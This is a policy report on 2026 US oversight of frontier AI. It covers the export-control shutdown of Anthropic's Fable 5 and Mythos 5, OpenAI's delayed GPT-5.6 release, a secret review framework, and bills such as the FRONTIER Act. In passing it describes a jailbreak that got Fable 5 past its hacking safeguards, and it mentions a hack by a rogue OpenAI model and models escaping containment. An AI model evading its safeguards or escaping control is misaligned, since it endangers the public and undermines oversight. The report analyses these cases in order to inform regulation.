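A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Events in June support this explanation. Officials made major decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with little involvement from CAISI, even though it had some of the government's strongest technical staff. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

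However, the White House caused some of the coordination problem itself. CNN reported that after the May announcement, the White House told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings and stop communicating with the public. Letting CAISI's staff back into those meetings would have been simpler than changing whom they report to.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also hurt a company, so a developer that has fallen out with the administration might hesitate to give an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to people who report to the president's advisers. The removal of Burns gives Anthropic a concrete reason to worry about this.

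NIST normally earns trust by publishing its methods so that others can repeat its measurements. CAISI can publish only some of its methods, because a benchmark loses its value once developers can train on it, and some of its tests are classified. Its readers therefore rely more than usual on the independence of its testers. Under the new arrangement, Cairncross, who had reportedly helped to stop their publications in June, would be one of the two officials supervising them.

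The White House could coordinate more closely with CAISI without controlling its results. CAISI's leaders could brief Kratsios and Cairncross as often as they liked, while career scientists at NIST decided which tests to run, how to interpret the scores and when to publish unclassified results. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department is known to have announced such a safeguard.

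## The June 2026 order: a voluntary framework followed by export controls

CAISI's testing agreements let each developer decide when to release a model. President Trump kept to that principle in Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

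| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license before any foreign national can use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| June 30 – July 1 | Commerce lifts the license requirement; Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
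| July 8–9 | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6; OpenAI releases it generally |
| August 3 | A White House official confirms that the voluntary framework is final, but the text stays secret |
| October 30 | The government refuses to release the framework under the Freedom of Information Act |

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order assigned two tasks, due by August 1, to the Treasury, Homeland Security, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), which was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

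Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that "determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Determination" could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside the agency can catch errors.

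The test covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
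- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The order's 30-day period ends when a developer gives a covered model to a selected group of organizations, which can happen before public release. Many news reports, including CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and S&P Global (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else in November. The government's 30 days would start on August 2, and the order would not regulate the two months between September and November. If the period ran up to public release, the banks could have the model before the government had looked at it.

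NIST has a much smaller role in this order than it had in 2023, when President Biden made it responsible for writing the guidelines. The three departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of NIST, about the benchmark and the framework. The order does not name NIST among the agencies the NSA director is to consult on the determination. It also does not provide for public comment.

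Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing new models. This limit applies only to what officials do under section 3, and section 5 confirms that the Commerce Department keeps the powers Congress has given it in other laws. The action against Anthropic therefore did not violate the order, although it was hard to reconcile with the order's promise of voluntary cooperation.

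### The directive of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that were supposed to block its strongest hacking abilities. It gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An administration official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when this failed (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). A second official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate.

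Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, he told the company to apply for a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was needed. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

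The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

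Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Transformer had found little sign that CAISI's tests influenced the decision.

The useful test is whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not already get elsewhere. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position that it did not, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence.

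An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration also made the motive for the directive hard to judge. In February, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Some observers thought Anthropic had prompted the directive itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

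### How using a hosted model became an export

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as a machine tool or a file of blueprints. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers. A user sends it a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce treated this as an export in four steps:

1. **The statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
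2. **The letter.** BIS can privately inform a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. This is called an "is-informed" letter. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.
3. **The grounds.** Lutnick cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
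4. **The "deemed export".** Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

By this reasoning, if a French engineer in Chicago types a question into Fable 5, Anthropic has exported something to France, even if the server is in Virginia.

The ban on foreigners shut out Americans too. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have tried to block connections from other countries if the directive had covered only people abroad. But the directive also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and an internet address does not reveal a user's citizenship.

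Business customers made this harder still. Many of them reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that this software can include internal tools and automated agents that foreign employees use indirectly. Anthropic might see only that a bank's software had sent a request, not which employee had prompted it.

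Reddie suggests that switching the models off for everyone may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic probably had no other option that evening that didn't risk penalties. With more time, it could have drawn up a list of approved organizations, as Commerce did when it first eased the restrictions two weeks later.

### Was the directive lawful?

The government's best argument is that Congress wrote the 2018 act broadly so that Commerce could react to new technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis to fear that foreign military intelligence services would use them.

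Commerce could also argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to use this argument but finds it weak, because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. The regulations restrict the release of source code, which programmers write and can read, to foreigners in the United States. They exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

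The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology. If Fable 5 wrote something necessary for building a controlled item, the user would clearly have received it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that they would help someone make.

Opponents of the directive can cite advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on those opinions in building their cloud businesses, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though legislators also write bills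 to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

The directive was also much wider than its stated grounds. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the directive's license requirement also covered Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent".

Commerce had its strongest case for covering foreign employees who could access the model weights, because the weights are the technology. Its case for covering ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone the directive affected, was much weaker.

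No court is known to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### Anthropic's return and OpenAI's delay

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He dropped the license requirement for use of Mythos 5 by "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, by their foreign employees and by Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

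He withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations. The Atlantic Council objected that the two sides had negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not use them to learn what the government expects.

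Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

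Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access that day. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It hoped cooperating would lead to a wider release within weeks and help create a "repeatable process" for later models.

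That release came thirteen days later. On July 8, a source told Axios that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after testing by CAISI (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. NIST's testing center thus tested the model, although the order gave NIST only an advisory role.

The release of GPT-5.6 partly followed the order's sequence, with the government seeing the model first and trusted partners next. But the order gives the government no say over when a developer moves from trusted partners to the public. OpenAI accepted more government involvement in that decision than the voluntary scheme asked for.

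### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covered, who had read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

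Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government agreed that month on which records to search for. On October 30 it withheld everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in all. Its list of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes, still reveals a little:

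- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- **The legal authority** for it is the subject of a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government is withholding partly as legal advice.
- **The trusted partners** appear in 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI developers, that identify who could have a covered model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

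The government says the partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes, which suggests that developers propose names and officials clear them. The dates show that officials were clearing names more than a month before the framework was final and continued afterward. No known court ruling addresses whether the government may withhold the records.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers could see the benchmark's questions, they could train a model to do well on them or fail them on purpose. Hostile governments might also learn from a detailed threshold which hacking abilities worry the NSA most.

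However, developers cannot check a secret standard for themselves. Under the 2023 order, a developer could estimate the computing power it would use and see whether that passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2026, it can find out whether its model is "covered" only by asking the government, perhaps after spending heavily on a product whose release it may then have to delay.

Outsiders also cannot point out mistakes in the framework, whereas their comments on AI 800-1 led NIST to change its approach to thresholds and open models. Researchers cannot compare the NSA's results with their own, and state legislatures and buyers cannot refer to a text they have never seen.

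Secrecy also affects competition. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer might therefore plan its releases without knowing the rules its larger rivals have read.

The Atlantic Council proposes keeping technical details of the tests classified but publishing the criteria that expose a company to restrictions, which would protect the test questions and still let developers plan. The Federation of American Scientists would add outside checks. Federally funded research centers whose staff have security clearances would assess the benchmark, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but such centers already work with the agencies involved and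 do not depend on AI developers for money.

### Is this "de facto licensing"?

Critics across the political spectrum have called the result a de facto licensing system. A licensing system has three essential parts: a rule that forbids an activity without permission, an official who can grant or refuse permission, and a penalty for acting without it. Most also have published criteria and apply to everyone who carries out the activity.

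| Element | Anthropic, June 12–30 | OpenAI, June 26 – July 8 | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission required | Yes, for use by foreign nationals | Not by law; OpenAI waited for clearance | Not under the order; the framework's terms are secret |
| Official who can refuse | Secretary of Commerce | White House offices made the request; no known power to refuse | Officials clear trusted partners; any power over public release is unknown |
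| Penalty | Civil and criminal | None known; Anthropic's case was a warning | None in the order; BIS has hinted at export controls |
| Published criteria | No | No | No |
| Applies to all similar developers | No, one company | No, one company | Unknown |

The Anthropic directive had all three essential parts, so the term "de facto" understates it. For eighteen days, Anthropic legally needed a license to let foreigners use two of its models. But Commerce imposed the requirement on one company, after the models were in use, and then withdrew it.

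GPT-5.6 is the case that best fits the phrase "de facto licensing". OpenAI's public statements show that it wanted to release the model, but it held back at the government's request until officials agreed, even though no known law required it to wait. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious about a model with strong hacking abilities, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight.

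The claim is plausible but unproven for the period since August. The emails about trusted partners show that officials continued to help decide who got early access. There is no public record of officials refusing a general release under the framework, or of a developer facing consequences for ignoring it.

The strongest evidence of a continuing threat is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, who heads the export-control agency BIS, said it has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a developer that skips the order's voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this. Developers therefore have good reason to treat the framework as compulsory, although no court has settled the legal questions that determine whether BIS could carry out the threat.

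The framework also lacks some protections that licensing usually provides. An ordinary license applicant can read the criteria, receive a decision and often appeal. OpenAI received no formal decision it could challenge in court.

### Who should decide, and under what rules?

The administration says its system is voluntary and the June action responded to a particular danger. Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said BIS does not need approval from other departments to send an is-informed letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications.

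In September, Trump and six companies chose another voluntary measure, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point plan, which covers internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the plan as keeping to self-regulation.

Objections to the government's unchecked power came from both the right and the left. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the directive violated four principles: rules should be public, people should know them before they act, officials should stay within clear legal authority, and similar cases should be treated alike. In his view, the directive failed because the public learned of it from Anthropic, almost nobody had expected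 it, its legal basis was doubtful, and other developers with similar models received no such letter. OpenAI's delay two weeks later weakens the last point a little because it shows that Anthropic was not the only target, though OpenAI received a request before its launch rather than a threat of prosecution afterward, as Anthropic did.

The liberal Center for American Progress worried more about how a president could abuse this power. In the center's paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner imagined officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secret lists make it possible because nobody outside the government and the developer would know.

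Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a way to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wanted Congress to provide one, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the night of the directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

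Others objected that the order did too little. Three days after Trump signed it, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order created the structure for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the problems.

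Most of the critics want Congress to write the rules, so these positions are closer than they look. Members of Congress have begun to introduce bills. The Atlantic Council's plan is among the most detailed. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence.

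The expiry date would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. The written finding would have mattered more because it would have let Anthropic contest specific evidence and let Congress judge whether the jailbreak justified the response.

Under the plan, NIST's CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict a model only based on a written CAISI finding. This would replace an improvised process with a clear division of work, but CAISI would need more staff and a permanent director. Developers might also stop sharing models voluntarily if a bad result could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council responds that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer, so the government would need another reliable way to find out what a new model can do.

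## What survives when an order is revoked, and attempts to write the duties into statute

Most critics of the Fable 5 shutdown wanted Congress to write the rules for restricting AI models. A president can write such rules faster, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 by including it in a long list of rescinded Biden orders.

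### What ended at once, and what agencies had to review

The revocation ended instructions that agencies had not yet carried out. The Commerce Department no longer had to collect reports on large training runs, and OMB no longer had to tell agencies how to label their own synthetic content. NIST no longer had to finish AI 800-1, its draft guideline on misuse.

The revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done. Trump dealt with that three days later in Executive Order 14179, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Section 5 set up a review:

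1. Three White House advisers, on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security, had to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order.
2. They had to identify actions that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy.
3. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. Where this took time, agencies had to grant any exemptions that the existing rules allowed.

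The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which is broad enough to justify keeping or dropping almost any document. Section 5 did not require the advisers to publish their findings, and there is no known public list of the actions they identified.

Only OMB had a deadline. It had 60 days to revise two memos, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it. It issued the replacements on April 3, ten days late.

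The words "consistent with applicable law" protected some actions more than others. An agency would normally have needed a new rulemaking to repeal a final regulation, but NIST could have taken a guidance document off its website the same day.

### Why most of NIST's work survived

NIST is not known to have withdrawn any document that it finished under the 2023 order.

| Work | Position in December 2026 | Main reason |
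|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Available; NIST must keep updating it | Congress requires it |
| Generative AI profile, AI 600-1 | Final | Finished before the revocation |
| Secure-development profile, SP 800-218A | Final | Finished before the revocation |
| Synthetic content report, AI 100-4 | Final | Finished before the revocation |
| Misuse guideline, AI 800-1 | Second draft; no known final version | Unfinished |
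| OMB's AI memoranda | Replaced in April 2025 | The new president wanted a different policy, but statutes still required one |
| CAISI | Still testing models, under a new name | New officials wanted it |
| Reports on large training runs | Lapsed | No final rule or new sponsor |

A statute gives the strongest protection. Congress requires NIST to maintain the AI RMF, even if the president dislikes it. But the law doesn't protect the framework's wording, so the administration could still ask NIST to rewrite it.

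The effect of finishing a document is clearest in the contrast between AI 600-1, which NIST finished, and AI 800-1, which stalled as a draft. Both came from section 4.1 of the 2023 order, and Congress had required neither. NIST can leave a final document online with almost no work, but a draft needs staff time and someone who wants it finished. CAISI's small staff and new priorities are more likely reasons for the stall than opposition to the subject, because the new administration also wanted CAISI to study cyberattacks and biological weapons.

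Texas wrote NIST's AI 600-1 profile into its AI law five months after the revocation. That gives NIST a reason to keep the profile available, but it doesn't explain why the profile survived until then.

CAISI's survival depended on a new political sponsor, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could have closed it but redirected it instead. Other work returned under Trump's June 2026 order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble tasks in the 2023 order he had revoked.

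### The AI Action Plan's assignments

Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House released it on July 23, 2025, one day late. The lobbying firm BGR Group counts more than 90 federal actions in its 28 pages and describes them as work for the following year. NIST says the plan names it in "a large number of recommended policy actions". These are some of the main ones:

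| Recommended action | Known work that fits it |
|---|---|
| Evaluate national security risks in frontier models | Testing agreements with five developers |
| Build an AI evaluations ecosystem | Drafts on benchmark testing (January 2026) and on measuring how much AI helps people with a task (autumn 2026) |
| Improve the federal response to AI incidents | Practices for incidents during training and testing (autumn 2026) |
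| Promote secure-by-design AI | Request for information on the security of AI agents (January 2026) |
| Check Chinese models for censorship and propaganda | Included at first; a congressman complained in August 2026 that newer evaluations left it out |
| Remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the AI RMF | No known revised edition |
| Combat synthetic media in the legal system | No known product |

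NIST might have done some of this without the plan. Two of the five testing agreements, for example, date from 2024.

An executive order can require NIST to act by saying it "shall" publish a named document within 270 days, while a "recommended policy action" lets the agency decide what to produce and when. Neither gives the public a right to sue, and either can prompt an agency to act if its leaders want to please the president. When recommendations replace requirements, the main loss is accountability. Stanford researchers could divide the 2023 order into 150 requirements and check which were late, but under the Action Plan outsiders can list what NIST has started and rarely say that it has missed a deadline.

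### Bills that would make the duties permanent

Several proposals in Congress would put some of this work into law. They differ most in whether the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model.

| Proposal | Main federal body | Who could stop a model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to establish CAISI | CAISI | No known power | Approved by the House Science Committee in June; no known floor vote |
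| Great American AI Act | CAISI | No known power | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July; no known committee vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security | Unveiled in July; no known committee vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | A federal court | Leaked in October; Anthropic is revising it |

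The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 to advance a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it became law, a future Secretary could redirect CAISI but could not abolish it alone. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the maximum of $10 million that Congress appropriated for 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need.

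The committee also approved bills directing NIST to run a voluntary program for tracking AI flaws, pilot voluntary resources for documenting models, and support standards for tracing the origin of digital content. The bills would require work that NIST "may" do now, but companies could still ignore the results.

**The Great American AI Act.** Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published this 269-page draft on June 4. It would have established CAISI in statute, set rules for frontier developers, and overridden many state AI laws for three years. CAISI would have checked that developers complied, and the draft would have authorized $300 million for it over three years, according to the news story *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*.

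The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called it the best federal framework yet introduced but said Congress should not pass it in that form. The institute wanted a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

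The **AI Kill Switch Act**, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu unveiled the bill after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

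### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It grew out of their June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)), but they gave the main role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. They also removed the draft's three-year expiration on the override of state law.

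The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later stages of training toward the total. Duties increase with a developer's size, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026):

- **All frontier developers** must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
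- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor checks every year that they have followed it.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It assesses whether the developer's safety measures are adequate.

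The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers, both through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The summary lists no role for NIST. Developers would have to describe how they incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, so NIST's guidance could count much as it does in California.

The AI RMF does not define acceptable risk, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does, treating safety measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore justify more danger than one selling a shopping assistant. Someone would also have to measure the benefits and the risk. Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a license, and the Under Secretary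 would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

Those methods may not be ready in 180 days. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with a similar plan from OpenAI, whose main requirements rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". It could also be hard to punish a verifier for a bad method. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main deterrent would therefore have to be the threat of losing a license.

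### What the act would have changed for Fable 5

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

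Suppose the act had been law when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026:

1. **June 12:** The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. He can skip the usual warning if he explains in writing why the risk is too urgent.
2. **By June 22:** Anthropic applies for a hearing. It gets to see the evidence, and the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. **By July 22:** The Secretary decides, within 30 days of the application.
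4. **By July 27:** The provisional order lapses unless he has replaced it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. He can renew a final order only by making a new finding.

Anthropic could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, a court could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The actual restrictions lasted 18 days, so the act would not necessarily have ended them sooner.

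The required showing would have helped Anthropic more. If the jailbreak exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, as Anthropic said, the Secretary would have struggled to connect the jailbreak to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could cite a different reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence, and rely on export controls again. The bill also might not have covered Fable 5. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 was one of them, the bill would have given the Secretary no power over it and Anthropic no protection from other measures.

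The Under Secretary could not fix that second gap, because the bill only lets her raise the threshold. She must consider advances in algorithms when reviewing it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 in its policy framework and suggested that capabilities might eventually be a better measure.

If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would override Homeland Security's shutdown power on these grounds unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders.

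### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16. The company had been circulating it in Congress.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards for evaluators? | The Under Secretary, who also licenses them | Nobody; evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who must have a model evaluated? | Very large developers | The developers it covers |
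| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What must the government show? | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same |
| What review is there? | A hearing at Commerce, then a court | A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce |
| What happens to state law? | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | The same, and states could not suspend a model because of such risks |

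The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce stop the model before defending the decision, while Anthropic's draft requires it to convince a judge first. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) sees this as the work of a company trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it.

Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard after the events of June, but the draft favors the developer in that decision. According to Hashim, the court must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it need not consider the harm from leaving the model available. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft also gives Commerce no power to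 set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

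Both proposals would displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Texas's protection for companies that follow NIST's generative AI profile would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because that protection concerns discrimination and other intentional wrongdoing.

### Prospects in Congress

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

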